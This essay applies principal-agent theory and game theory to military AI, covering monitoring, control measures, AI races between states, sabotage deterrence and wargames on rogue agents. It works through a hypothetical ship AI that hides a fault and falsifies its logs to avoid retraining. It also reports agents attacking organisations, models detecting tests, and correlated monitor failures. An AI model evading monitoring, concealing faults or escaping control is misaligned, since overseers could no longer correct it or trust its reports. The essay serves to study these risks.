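Suppose a general sees a 30 per cent chance that ministers will notice his foot-dragging and an 80 per cent chance that they will punish him if they do. He rates the harm of losing his post at 10 and the benefit of shirking at 1. His expected punishment is 0.3 × 0.8 × 10 = 2.4, which exceeds 1, so he complies. If he decides that the president is too weak to fire him and lowers his estimate of the chance of punishment, if noticed, to 10 per cent, the expected punishment falls to 0.3, so he shirks even though the monitoring is as good as before.

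### Professionalism and principle

Samuel Huntington, whose *The Soldier and the State* (1957) dominated the subject for decades, relied much less on punishment. He thought governments should give officers autonomy in military matters, and that a professional officer corps would in return stay out of politics and obey. In *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security Practitioners*, Blankshain (2020) calls this internal control because it works through the officers' own ethic, whereas Feaver's monitoring and punishment are external.

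Huntington's argument looks circular, because he defines professional officers partly by their willingness to obey and then explains their obedience by their professionalism. Feaver keeps a role for professionalism, but treats honour as one of several preferences officers have, along with a dislike of needless risk and a wish for autonomy. In the formula, a strong sense of honour reduces the gain from shirking. In a 2021 article that the National Defense University assigns to senior officers, Feaver and Richard Kohn wrote that American officers still learn Huntington's model as the normal one. Civilians generally act on a different model, in which they decide where military autonomy ends and have "a right to be wrong".

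Jeff Donnithorne, an Air Force officer, later amended Feaver's theory. In *Principled Agents*, he argues that the American services interpret ambiguous policies through their own cultures and rarely ask whether to comply, only how. Jim Golby, an Army strategist, objects in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Four Guardians* that senior officers do sometimes try to avoid missions they think unwise. He adds that officers who act on principle may have the wrong principles.

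Donnithorne's amendment may suit AI better than the original theory does. Orders always leave gaps, and a trained model fills them with what it learned in training, much as a military service fills them with its culture. For example, the agents in Anthropic's sandbox tests often treated anything not forbidden as permitted. Golby's warning applies to them too, because a model can follow its training faithfully and still do something its commander would never have allowed.

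### Replacing the officer with an AI

An AI may not care about anything a government can take away. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, quotes two legal scholars who point out that robots don't necessarily care about money and "will maximize whatever they are programmed to maximize". If punishment takes away nothing the system cares about, any gain is enough to make it shirk, however good the monitoring is. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) notes that a principal who wants to change an AI's incentives has to know what "motivates" it, or assume that it responds as people do.

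Experiments give some reason to doubt that assumption. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, ran a simulated town of AI agents that could steal, assault each other and burn down buildings. In one study, the median time between an agent's punishment and its next crime was one hour of game time. A single agent received 54 of the 57 punishments, but its instructions had set it up to cause conflict, so punishment could deter it only by outweighing those instructions. Among some of the other agents, better proof of guilt was associated with less crime. All the agents ran on Grok models, which the researchers chose as a worst case.

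*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports a similar result from a game in which players contribute tokens. When players could punish each other, people's final-round contributions rose by about twelve tokens, while AI agents' contributions fell slightly.

In *Law in Silico* (2025), simulated citizens committed fewer crimes as the stated penalties grew, and none in three scenarios once serious consequences were likely. Describing penalties can therefore change what a model does. But the model was simulating people, so it may have been predicting how a person would react to the threat of prison. A commander would need to know whether the model reacts to threats against itself.

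If retraining or shutdown does matter to a system, the threat gives it a reason to behave but also a reason to hide misbehaviour. Suppose the patrol vessel's software assigns a penalty of 10 to retraining and a gain of 1 to hiding a fault. With the general's odds of detection and punishment, it would report the fault. Now suppose it can falsify its logs, which cuts the chance of detection from 30 to 5 per cent but takes effort equivalent to a penalty of 0.5. The expected punishment falls to 0.05 × 0.8 × 10 = 0.4. Adding the effort brings the total to 0.9, slightly less than the gain, so the system hides the fault and falsifies the logs.

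A penalty of 20 would restore compliance in this example, unless the software found a better way to hide the fault. With a penalty of only 1, the software would still hide the fault, but it wouldn't falsify its logs, because that would save it just 0.2. The navy would then have a much better chance of catching it.

Officers also cover up their mistakes, but most of them accept that the government is entitled to punish them. Feaver writes that the power to punish rests on "the willingness of the military to be punished", and he doubts whether his theory applies without it. Developers can try to train an AI to accept correction in the same way, but punishment would then depend on the training it was meant to back up. They could also give the system interests of its own, so that a government had something to threaten. Kolt warns that this would create the conflict of interest that principals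 try to avoid.

Retraining can still be useful if the system is indifferent to it. Unlike the threat of dismissal, which influences an officer beforehand, retraining changes the system afterwards, so it is closer to a repair than a punishment. Somebody therefore has to find the fault before retraining can correct it.

**The gain from shirking.** Feaver can say roughly what generals want, so civilians know to be suspicious when generals ask for more troops or more freedom. Nobody can do the same for an AI, because its training may have given it goals that nobody intended. Kolt adds that AI agents often do harm because they are incompetent rather than disloyal. An agent that gives a wrong answer because the question is unfamiliar gains nothing from the error, so changing its incentives won't help.

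A commercial model also has two principals, the company that trained it and the commander who gives it orders. Many scholars have assumed that when a military's masters disagree, as the president and Congress might, it can gain autonomy by playing them off against each other. Harnly tested this on three disputes involving the US Air Force and found that it doesn't reliably happen. In one, the Air Force preferred less autonomy. An analyst should therefore find out which principal a model obeys when their instructions conflict, rather than assume that having two lets it do as it likes.

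**The chance of detection.** Kolt expects AI agents to be hard to monitor because they work at superhuman speed and scale, and because people often can't judge whether they did a complex task well. Other AI systems could do the monitoring, but they may have the same blind spots. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. A navy that upgrades its monitoring AI whenever it upgrades the AI on its ships could therefore make the monitor more likely to miss the ships' mistakes.

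### When copies fail together

Human subordinates monitor each other to some extent. Feaver counts rivalry between the services among the "fire alarms" that warn civilians of shirking. A navy that installs the same software on every vessel loses much of this protection.

Suppose ten patrol vessels develop the same steering fault, and each captain has a 5 per cent chance of hiding it. If human captains decide independently, there is about a 60 per cent chance that all ten report the fault and about a one in ten trillion chance that all ten hide it. If one captain hides it, at least one other will almost certainly report it. Now suppose that ten copies of one model run the vessels and always make the same decision. There is a 95 per cent chance that all ten report the fault and a 5 per cent chance that none does. In both cases, an average of 0.5 faults per fleet go unreported, so a test that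 measured only the average would miss the difference.

Real copies don't always agree, since their situations differ and their outputs are partly random. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how closely the errors of such copies match. They had groups of AI agents bet on the answers to factual questions. Among agents running on the same model, the correlation between errors was about 0.70, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. They used a standard formula to convert this into an effective number of independent forecasters, where *N* is the number of agents and *ρ* the correlation:

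*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

| Group | Correlation between errors | Effective number of independent forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 independent forecasters | 0 | 10 |
| 10 copies of one model | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| 40 copies of one model | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| 10 agents from different model families | 0.40 | 2.2 |

The figure can't rise above 1/0.70, or about 1.4, however many copies the group has. In the experiment, a market of ten agents was right 67.6 per cent of the time, no better than a single agent, which was right 70.2 per cent of the time. Much of the correlation came from a common training step that teaches models to give the kind of answer people prefer. Begin and colleagues tested fairly small open models, and only on question-answering, so the exact figures may not hold for an AI that runs a ship.

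Mixing model families helped, but less than a buyer might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that using several different models is "not a panacea", and that errors are more correlated among larger models and among models from the same company. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) suggests that counting suppliers may overstate how different their models are. Instead of counting suppliers, a navy could give its candidate monitors the same set of known false reports and count the reports that every monitor misses.

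Engineers who find a flaw in one copy of an AI can update every copy to fix it, which is much faster than retraining a thousand officers. But the same update can introduce a new flaw into all the copies at once.

### What principal-agent theory can say about AI

Some economists think the theory gives reasons for optimism. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson argued that fears of AI takeover don't fit the large literature on how subordinates fail their principals. In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, the AI risk researcher Stuart Armstrong replied that Hanson was assuming institutions or rivals would stop AI systems from abusing their position. If they couldn't, Armstrong argued, most of the literature would be irrelevant.

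Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, searched that literature and consulted economists. They concluded that it provides little evidence either way, for several reasons:

- Economists rarely study a principal who is less capable than the subordinate. Carlier and Davidson found only two papers with a principal whose reasoning was more limited.
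- Most models assume that the principal knows every action the subordinate could take. The fear about AI is that it will do something nobody thought of, and these models rule that out from the start.
- Most models also assume that courts will enforce contracts.
- Small changes in a model's assumptions can reverse its results, so findings about salespeople or company directors may not carry over to AI.

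Hanson responded that every theory rests on assumptions, and that people who think AI is radically different from other subordinates have to argue for that view. His response is reasonable for an AI about as capable as its supervisors, but less persuasive for one that controls most of what its supervisors know.

Carlier and Davidson think new models could estimate "agency rents", the benefits a subordinate can extract because its principal can't monitor it perfectly. These rents tend to rise with the complexity of the task and fall with competition between subordinates, which could be strong among AI systems because they are easy to copy. But a government with a good estimate still wouldn't know what the system would do with its gains. If a guard saves his wages, buys a gun and shoots his employer, the shooting doesn't count as an agency rent. Carlier and Davidson suggest studying leaders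 whose own guards killed them, which may be a closer comparison than most of the economics.

They also argue that people would soon stop using AI systems if they couldn't enforce agreements with them. That depends on people noticing the problem, and the patrol vessel's owner didn't notice it.

The theory is therefore more useful to an analyst as a source of questions than of predictions. It helps the analyst ask what the subordinate knows that its principal doesn't, and what the principal could do about shirking.

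### Controls that don't depend on punishment

Civilian control has always depended on more than punishment. Blankshain cites a list by the political scientist Lindsay Cohn that also includes institutions that support civilian authority, competent civilian leaders, a culture of obedience, and small differences between civilian and military preferences. An AI's owner has rough equivalents of these.

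Selection means choosing a system with a good record, but that record is only as reliable as the tests behind it, and many models can now detect when they are being tested. Training is the closest equivalent to Huntington's professionalism, and the same objection about circularity applies. Calling a model "aligned" because it obeys doesn't explain why it obeys or whether it will keep obeying. Both methods are worthwhile, but neither stops a system that has learned the wrong objective.

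Limiting an AI system's authority works whatever its goals are. A vessel whose software can't change its own patrol area or edit its sensor logs has fewer ways to cause trouble. Economists have studied how much freedom a principal should give a subordinate, but Carlier and Davidson point out that these economists assume the limits will hold. With an AI system, engineers have to establish that the limits hold.

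The remaining option is to check an act before it takes effect instead of penalising it afterwards. Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested this in their simulated town, using software that compared each action with fixed rules and refused the forbidden ones. It blocked 341 attempted crimes in 18 runs, and no crime took place. Two of the three researchers had designed the checking protocol themselves, though they registered their plans in advance and published their data. The agents also had no way to attack the protocol, whereas a capable system at sea might.

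Whoever runs the checks also has to be trustworthy. In another of their studies, the agents belonged to three organisations, one of which ran the checks for all three. When that organisation cheated, 71 crimes by its own agents got through. When each organisation instead verified a shared record for itself, the same cheating achieved nothing. A navy could apply this lesson by keeping the checking software, and the people who maintain it, separate from the system it checks and from that system's supplier.

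Checks like these work only for acts that a rule can identify. Software can block a course that enters a rival's waters because it can compare the vessel's position with a map. But it can't detect a false report from its format alone, and Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that their rules couldn't determine whether a message was misleading. Headquarters would still need a direct link from the sensor to catch the unreported steering fault.

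### The case for commanding AI agents

Cody Nichols, a major and cyber officer in the US Air Force, argues in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (2026) that the armed forces should stop talking about "using" AI, because AI agents that carry out a commander's intent while out of contact are subordinates rather than tools. He bases much of this on his hobby of running dozens of AI agents on computers in his basement, which he has done since 2023. Their mission is to buy underpriced AI hardware before resellers can.

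His first claim is that agents can receive a commander's intent, the purpose behind an order, which lets a subordinate adapt when the plan fails. His evidence is that he tried to convey intent to agents, failed, and eventually learned how. But an agent that understands the intent may still not follow it. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that the attack was outside their task and went ahead anyway.

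His second claim is that commanders should qualify agents for particular tasks, as they do people, instead of relying on a general measure of ability. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, solved a 30-hour robotics task six times out of six but failed twice on a ten-second task that a much older model had solved. A commander who knew only about the 30-hour task would misjudge how the model would do on the short one. This is good advice whether the AI is a tool or a subordinate. But a record of what an agent can do doesn't by itself show what it will do when nobody is watching.

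Nichols's third claim concerns what he calls the "agentic burden of command". When a person fails, the armed forces can retrain, dismiss or punish them. An agent has no career to end and no guilty mind in law, so the commander who sent it bears the whole burden. Copies of one model may also fail together. Nichols wants commanders to take responsibility for this risk, so that nobody can use their agents' actions as an excuse.

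He proposes a year of pilot units, each staffed by ten people and AI agents. The ten would include a commander, a lawyer to set limits before missions, and an officer to certify the technology. The units would begin with intelligence and cyber operations and would not use physical force. They would keep records of model versions, orders, human interventions and the tasks the agents gave each other. These precautions are sensible, provided the agents can't edit the records.

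Nichols also wants units to control their own models, so that a supplier or a cut cable can't disable them. This would leave each model with a single commander. However, he removes some of the refusals that developers build into models, and he suggests that military engineers do the same. Although some refusals only protect the developer, others may be the closest thing the model has to a professional ethic. He accepts that removing refusals is imprecise and wants officials to retest an altered model before a unit uses it.

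In Nichols's proposal, calling an AI a subordinate does little to control it. He trusts his agents because he can limit them with guardrails, restricted tools and kill switches, which a careful engineer would also use to control a dangerous machine. He thinks NSPM-11's phrase "respect the chain of command" implies a subordinate that can choose whether to obey. If so, the phrase describes the problem but doesn't solve it. He also mentions that the US Army classes its mine-detecting dogs as tools but gives the dog teams missions and tracks their readiness, so an army can manage something carefully without reclassifying it.

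Calling an AI agent a subordinate does settle who answers for it, and this can improve control indirectly. Feaver's formula may fail for the AI, but it still works for the commander, who has a career to lose. If a commander gains 1 by skipping the checks on an agent and expects a punishment of 2.4 for doing so, the commander will probably make sure the checks are done. The penalty should be for skipping the checks rather than for every failure they uncover. Otherwise the commander, like the software that falsified its logs, will have a reason to hide failures.

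## Redoing the two-state analysis when the AI can harm both sides

A government that skips the checks on an AI agent to get ahead of a rival has no superior to punish it, as a commander does, so how careful it is depends on what it expects to gain and lose. If the AI is assumed to be a tool, haste often looks worthwhile, because speed may win an advantage and a failure mostly hurts the state that made the mistake. A system that can harm both states changes this calculation, but the effect is less simple than people often suppose.

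### A worked game

The numbers in this game are invented for illustration. Two rival navies each choose whether to field AI patrol vessels quickly, with little testing, or carefully. If only one fields them quickly, its state gains 4 from the lead and the other state loses 4. If both make the same choice, neither gets an advantage.

Suppose the AI is a tool, and each fast system has a 10 per cent chance of a failure that reduces its owner's payoff by 10. Going fast then carries an expected loss of 1. Against a careful rival, a fast state gets 4 − 1 = 3 and a careful one gets 0. Against a fast rival, a fast state gets −1 and a careful one gets −4. Going fast is a dominant choice, meaning that it is better whatever the rival does. The states are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both go fast and get −1 each, although both would have got 0 if they had been careful.

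Now suppose the AI is an agent, and each fast system has a 10 per cent chance of a loss of control that does damage *L* to both states. The two systems fail independently, and two failures do no more damage than one. If both states go fast, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent.

- Against a careful rival, going fast yields 4 − 0.1*L* and being careful yields 0, so fast is better if *L* is below 40.
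- Against a fast rival, going fast yields −0.19*L* and being careful yields −4 − 0.1*L*, so fast is better if *L* is below about 44 (4 divided by 0.09).

Fast therefore still dominates when *L* is below 40. Between 40 and about 44, each side does best by matching the other's choice, and above about 44, careful dominates.

| One state's expected result | Tool | Agent, *L* = 10 | Agent, *L* = 42 | Agent, *L* = 50 |
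|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It goes fast, rival careful | 3 | 3 | −0.2 | −1 |
| It is careful, rival fast | −4 | −5 | −8.2 | −9 |
| Both fast | −1 | −1.9 | −8.0 | −9.5 |

Sharing the harm doesn't by itself deter either state from racing. When *L* is 10, both still race, and each loses 1.9 instead of 1. A state in this game considers only its own losses, so it becomes careful when those are large enough, whether or not its rival suffers too. Sharing the harm even makes a race slightly harder to stop. Careful dominates only once the loss passes 44, compared with 40 if a failure hurt only its owner, because a careful state is still exposed to its rival's system and so benefits less from its own caution.

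But each state's interest in the other's failures does change. If the AI is a tool, a navy has no reason to help its rival build safer vessels. If it is an agent and *L* is 30, both states go fast and each expects to lose 5.7. A state that gave its rival a technique for halving the rival's failure rate would cut its own expected loss to 4.35, even if it got nothing in return. Sharing safety techniques with a rival has a Cold War precedent. In 1962 John McNaughton, a Pentagon official, described America's new locks for nuclear weapons in a public speech, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar.

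Sharing a safety technique can backfire, though. When *L* is 50, both states are careful and expect to lose nothing. If a new technique halves the failure rate for both, a state that goes fast alone expects to gain 4 − 2.5 = 1.5, and going fast is again the dominant strategy. Both states then race, and each expects to lose about 4.9. An analyst who recommends a safety measure should therefore check whether it would also give states a reason to go fast.

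The value of a lead matters as much as the danger. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that AI leads don't last, since the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. If a lead is worth only 1, careful dominates once *L* passes about 11. But a lead of a few months could still decide a crisis during those months. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) suggests that the United States should become resilient enough to withstand a rival's advances instead of trying to win the race. If resilience on both sides cut the value of a lead from 4 to 2, careful would dominate once *L* passed about 22.

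### When the two states disagree about the danger

So far both states have known that the risk is 10 per cent. If *L* is 50 and one state believes the risk is only 5 per cent, that state expects going fast against a careful rival to yield 4 − 0.05 × 50 = 1.5, so it goes fast. The other state, which correctly puts the risk at 10 per cent, stays careful and expects to lose 9. At that risk, the optimistic state's true expectation is −1. Both states would have been better off if both had been careful, even though neither government miscalculated given its beliefs.

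The disagreement doesn't have to be this large. With *L* at 50, any state that puts the risk below 8 per cent will go fast against a careful rival. Test records could easily produce such a belief. By the 3/*n* rule, 60 clean independent trials let testers say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 5 per cent. The rule doesn't apply if the system behaves well only because it recognises tests, but a government that makes the tool assumption has no reason to suspect this. Two states with equally clean records could reach different conclusions because only one considered that the system might have aims.

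Suspicion can be enough to start a race when *L* is between 40 and 44. Suppose *L* is 42 and both governments know that the risk is 10 per cent, but one wrongly thinks the other believes it is 5 per cent. That government expects its rival to go fast, so its best reply is to go fast too. It would stay careful only if it were more than about 52 per cent sure that its rival would too. So each state needs to know about the danger and to know that the other knows.

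Karl Mueller makes a similar point in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. He argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, regardless of what it can actually do. In the same collection, James Fearon argues that even with AGI, a state is unlikely to be able to reliably disarm a well-prepared nuclear state in a first strike. If he is right but leaders don't believe him, one of them might still attack to stop a rival from developing AGI first.

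### What published race models add

Researchers have built several models of AI races. Most concern AGI or superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks) rather than patrol vessels, but building them requires answering the same questions about gain, harm and information.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's ability is drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, ability minus safety, builds the AI first. The chance that the AI works equals that team's safety level, and if it fails, everyone suffers a disaster. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

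When *n* teams know nothing about anyone's ability, including their own, each chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. With two teams, full enmity (*e* = 1) and *μ* = 1, the safety level is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five such teams, the chance rises to 80 per cent. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces it to zero.

Surprisingly, in the case with two teams and full enmity, letting each team learn its own ability raises the chance of disaster from 50 to about 67 per cent, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks to catch up. This is consistent with the lesson about shared beliefs, which concerns a different kind of information. Governments need to share evidence of how often systems go wrong, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found that it can be dangerous to know who is ahead. The two kinds of information are hard to separate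 in practice, since a frank report on how an agent broke out of its sandbox also reveals what the agent can do. An agreement to share information about incidents, like the one Horowitz proposes, would have to deal with this problem.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team with full enmity considers a rival's victory just as bad as a disaster. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows a catastrophe to be far worse than losing, however bitter the rivalry. In this model, two states each choose to pause or to race towards superintelligence, and a state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. In one version, the winner takes everything and ability largely decides who wins. If the states are evenly matched, their formulas imply that a mutual pause is stable once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. A state would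 pause while its rival kept racing only if a catastrophe were about 8.9 times as bad as a safe win is good.

If one state is ahead, Roussel and colleagues find another possible outcome, which they call "Subversion". The leader pauses because its lead allows it to, while the state behind sees an opportunity and races. An analyst who looks only for mutual racing or mutual restraint would miss this case. They also argue that a mutual pause is becoming more plausible because governments and the public increasingly fear losing control of AI, citing polls, open letters and new safety institutes. Their evidence stops in 2025, and the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy is evidence against their claim.

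A RAND model leads to a less hopeful conclusion about very large dangers. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries developing AGI at a baseline or an accelerated pace. The first to succeed gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If only one accelerates, the slower country has a chance *x* of coming first. Both bear a shared cost *c* if either accelerates. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*. For example, if *x* is 0.25 and coming first is worth 40 more than coming second, they race whenever *c* is below 10. If *c* is above 10, each does best by matching the other's pace.

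Being careful never dominates in this model, however large *c* is. Once one country accelerates, both suffer the full harm anyway, so the other gains nothing by holding back. In the worked game, however, a second fast system adds 9 percentage points to the risk, so a state that fears the danger enough will hold back even if its rival doesn't. An analyst therefore has to find out how much danger the second system adds. If both navies use copies of the same AI model, or models with the same flaw, the two systems may fail together. The second may then add almost no danger, which would make a race harder to leave.

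### The trust dilemma

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) criticises the case for racing to superintelligence on its own terms. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. But if a system could defeat any army, losing control of it would also threaten the state that built it. Katzke and Futerman add that such an advantage requires very fast progress, which leaves little time to develop ways of controlling the system. The rival also has a strong reason to interfere. It may steal the research to keep pace, or attack if it can't. Even if a state avoided both dangers, the few people in charge of the system might have too much power at home.

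They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, where each state prefers to hold back if the other does, but would rather race than be the only one holding back. In their example, both states get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. On these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that its rival will. This supports their claim that inspections could work even if they were far from perfect. But the threshold is low because of the large gap between 10 and 1. In the worked game with *L* at 42, where a state had to be about 52 per cent sure, inspectors would have a much harder job.

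Katzke and Futerman's optimism is also harder to justify for ordinary military AI. They draw on Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often reveal too much about a state's defences. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe found that this problem is worst for technologies that have many civilian uses and look the same in military use. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easier to inspect, because it would need huge data centres and be separate from the rest of the economy, but they accept that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. The software in a patrol vessel is nearly the worst case, because an inspector who examined it closely enough to judge its safety would also learn how to defeat it.

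In their paper for the RAND and Pennsylvania collection, Vaynman and Volpe suggest making military AI easier to tell apart, for instance with distinct hardware or watermarks that others can verify. A "cartel" of leading states and companies would enforce the standards. This could help a victim trace a runaway system to its owner, but not learn whether anyone had ordered the attack.

### Deterring a rival with the threat of sabotage

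If states can't trust each other to hold back, they might threaten each other instead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a version of this in *Superintelligence Strategy*, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that saw a rival making a dangerous bid for superintelligence would disable the project, starting with covert sabotage and moving on to open cyberattacks or physical strikes if necessary. Knowing this, neither state would make such a bid. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, but the threat is to act before the rival succeeds rather than to retaliate afterwards.

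The proposal makes more sense if AI can harm both sides. When the AI is a tool, a state's only reason to stop a rival's project is fear that it will work, but when the AI could escape the rival's control, the state also has to fear harm from the AI itself. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) suggests that one example of what should trigger sabotage is a country letting AI systems design their successors with little human oversight. It says that even the country's allies would then have reason to worry.

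Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that the threat of sabotage may not deter anyone. A state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or is sabotaged, so it might as well try. The worked game supports them. With *L* at 10, a lone fast state expects to gain 3. If its rival has a 75 per cent chance of stopping the project before it can do any good or harm, the expected gain falls to 0.75, which is still better than nothing. Sabotage deters only if the state would lose something besides the project. If sabotage also destroyed equipment worth 2, the expected result would be 0.75 − (0.75 × 2) = −0.75, and the state would hold back. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even if a state ignores it, because protecting a project against sabotage is expensive, slows the project down and reveals the state's intentions.

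Other critics doubt that states could act in time. David Abecassis argues that self-improving AI systems might reach superintelligence in days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months or years. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney think it would be hard to identify a saboteur. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage works even when nobody knows who carried it out. They compare it to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme, but those efforts did not prevent a war between the two countries in 2026. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that if projects became resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain.

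Hendrycks and Khoja say that many of these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. Root (2026) partly supports this in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. In his basic model of competition between the United States and China, each side's best choice is to sabotage the other, though both economies would grow fastest if they cooperated. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he adds shared dangers such as misalignment.

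Sabotage has a further problem when the targeted AI might have its own aims. A virus that corrupts a rival's monitoring software could leave the AI running but out of its owners' control. If the owners lost control without any sabotage, they might still blame a rival and retaliate. MAIM would therefore work best if states agreed on methods that only cut a system's power.

### Telling a loss of control from an attack

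Suppose during a dispute, software from state A spreads through state B's port and radar networks. B sees the same damage whether A ordered an attack or lost control of an agent. A says the AI acted without orders. That might be true, but it would also be a convenient excuse for a deliberate attack, because it is easy to make and hard to disprove.

Suppose B at first thinks an accident and an attack equally likely. It expects A to blame the AI 90 per cent of the time after an accident and 80 per cent of the time after an attack. The excuse then raises B's estimate that it was an accident only from 50 to 53 per cent. Now suppose A also hands over the agent's logs and shuts down every other copy. If a government would do this 60 per cent of the time after an accident but only 10 per cent of the time after an attack, B's estimate rises to 87 per cent. Evidence is convincing when an attacker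 would be reluctant to provide it, but an honest government may be reluctant too, since the logs could reveal how its forces work.

A may not know the truth either. Anthropic learned that its models had broken into three organisations only when it reviewed old test records, and the navy with the faulty patrol vessel would have learned nothing from its daily reports. A's leaders could sincerely deny an attack that their own software was carrying out. If the agent had falsified its logs, sharing them would mislead both governments.

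B can also make the opposite mistake and excuse a deliberate attack. If the excuse works once, other governments will use it. B could announce in advance that it will hold A responsible whatever the cause, which gives A a strong reason to keep control of its systems. But this also commits B to punishing accidents, possibly in the middle of a crisis. Whether the agent's conduct legally counts as A's own act is a separate question, which lawyers are unlikely to settle before B has to respond.

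This uncertainty adds to the fear of surprise attack, since a cyberattack on B's radars might be the start of a war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes the related argument that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to become a war. The Biden–Xi statement would not help B, since it covers only decisions to use nuclear weapons.

### RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercises

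RAND has tested how Americans with experience of government and security policy might handle such a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, October 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise called "Robot Insurgency". In each run, 11 to 14 players acted as senior officials advising the president. Current or former officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts filled the rest.

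When the game starts, a huge cyberattack has hit driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the game, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents did it. The agents, whose goals nobody knows, are spreading through networks worldwide and have begun taking over factories.

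In every run, the players argued about who was behind the attack, because their preferred response depended on the answer:

- If it was China, they saw an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also head off Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait.
- If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China.
- If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks and stop it from spreading.

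The players recognised that they could not do all of these at once. A government that mobilises against China in the Taiwan Strait will then struggle to get Chinese help with its networks. Fear of further attacks also pushed the players towards more aggressive responses before they knew who had attacked them.

The players looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. But they didn't know which systems were most vulnerable, or whether the government could shut down some without shutting down all of them. Private companies, some of them foreign, made and ran much of the equipment. In one run, players pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telephone and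 data networks they would need to coordinate a response.

Once they knew about the rogue agents, players in all four runs wanted to counterattack but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. They couldn't work out the AI's goals or how to communicate with it. In the two runs that discussed the public's role, players disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to destroy infected machines. They agreed that a back channel to China, set up before any crisis, would be valuable.

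The exercises don't show how likely such a crisis is, since RAND wrote the rogue AI into the story. They also leave out half of the two-state problem, because nobody played the Chinese government, which would have been trying to decide whether the United States had attacked it. After a week, the organisers told the players who was responsible, information a real government might not have. Without it, the players might have spent the second half of the exercise preparing for war with China while the agents kept spreading.

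### Why shared danger may not produce restraint

History only partly supports the hopeful reading of the worked game, that governments will be careful once they understand the danger. Abraham and colleagues cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a case where rivals recognised a shared risk and held back. But the Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and then expanded a huge secret biological weapons programme. The political scientist Nathan Sears studied why great powers have so often failed to remove threats to all of humanity, and saw this failure as a puzzle for theories in which states put their own survival first.

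Katzke and Futerman offer an explanation for why a government might build superintelligence even though it fully understands the danger. Suppose the United States thinks that building it carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, but that holding back leaves a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, with results it considers just as bad. A government that cares only about national survival will then build it. Katzke and Futerman think an agreement could change this by giving the government reason to believe its rival will hold back, which again raises the problem of inspection.

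The harm may also fall unequally. Suppose a loss of control would harm one state by 50 and the other by 20, perhaps because the second depends less on computer networks. The second state gains 2 by going fast against a careful rival, and fast is its dominant choice. The first stays careful and expects to lose 9. The result resembles the case where the two states disagreed about the risk, but sharing evidence won't change it, because the second state has made no mistake. The first could offer it a concession worth more than 2, such as a trade deal or limits on patrols, and still be better off. It would then need a way to check that the second state kept to the agreement.

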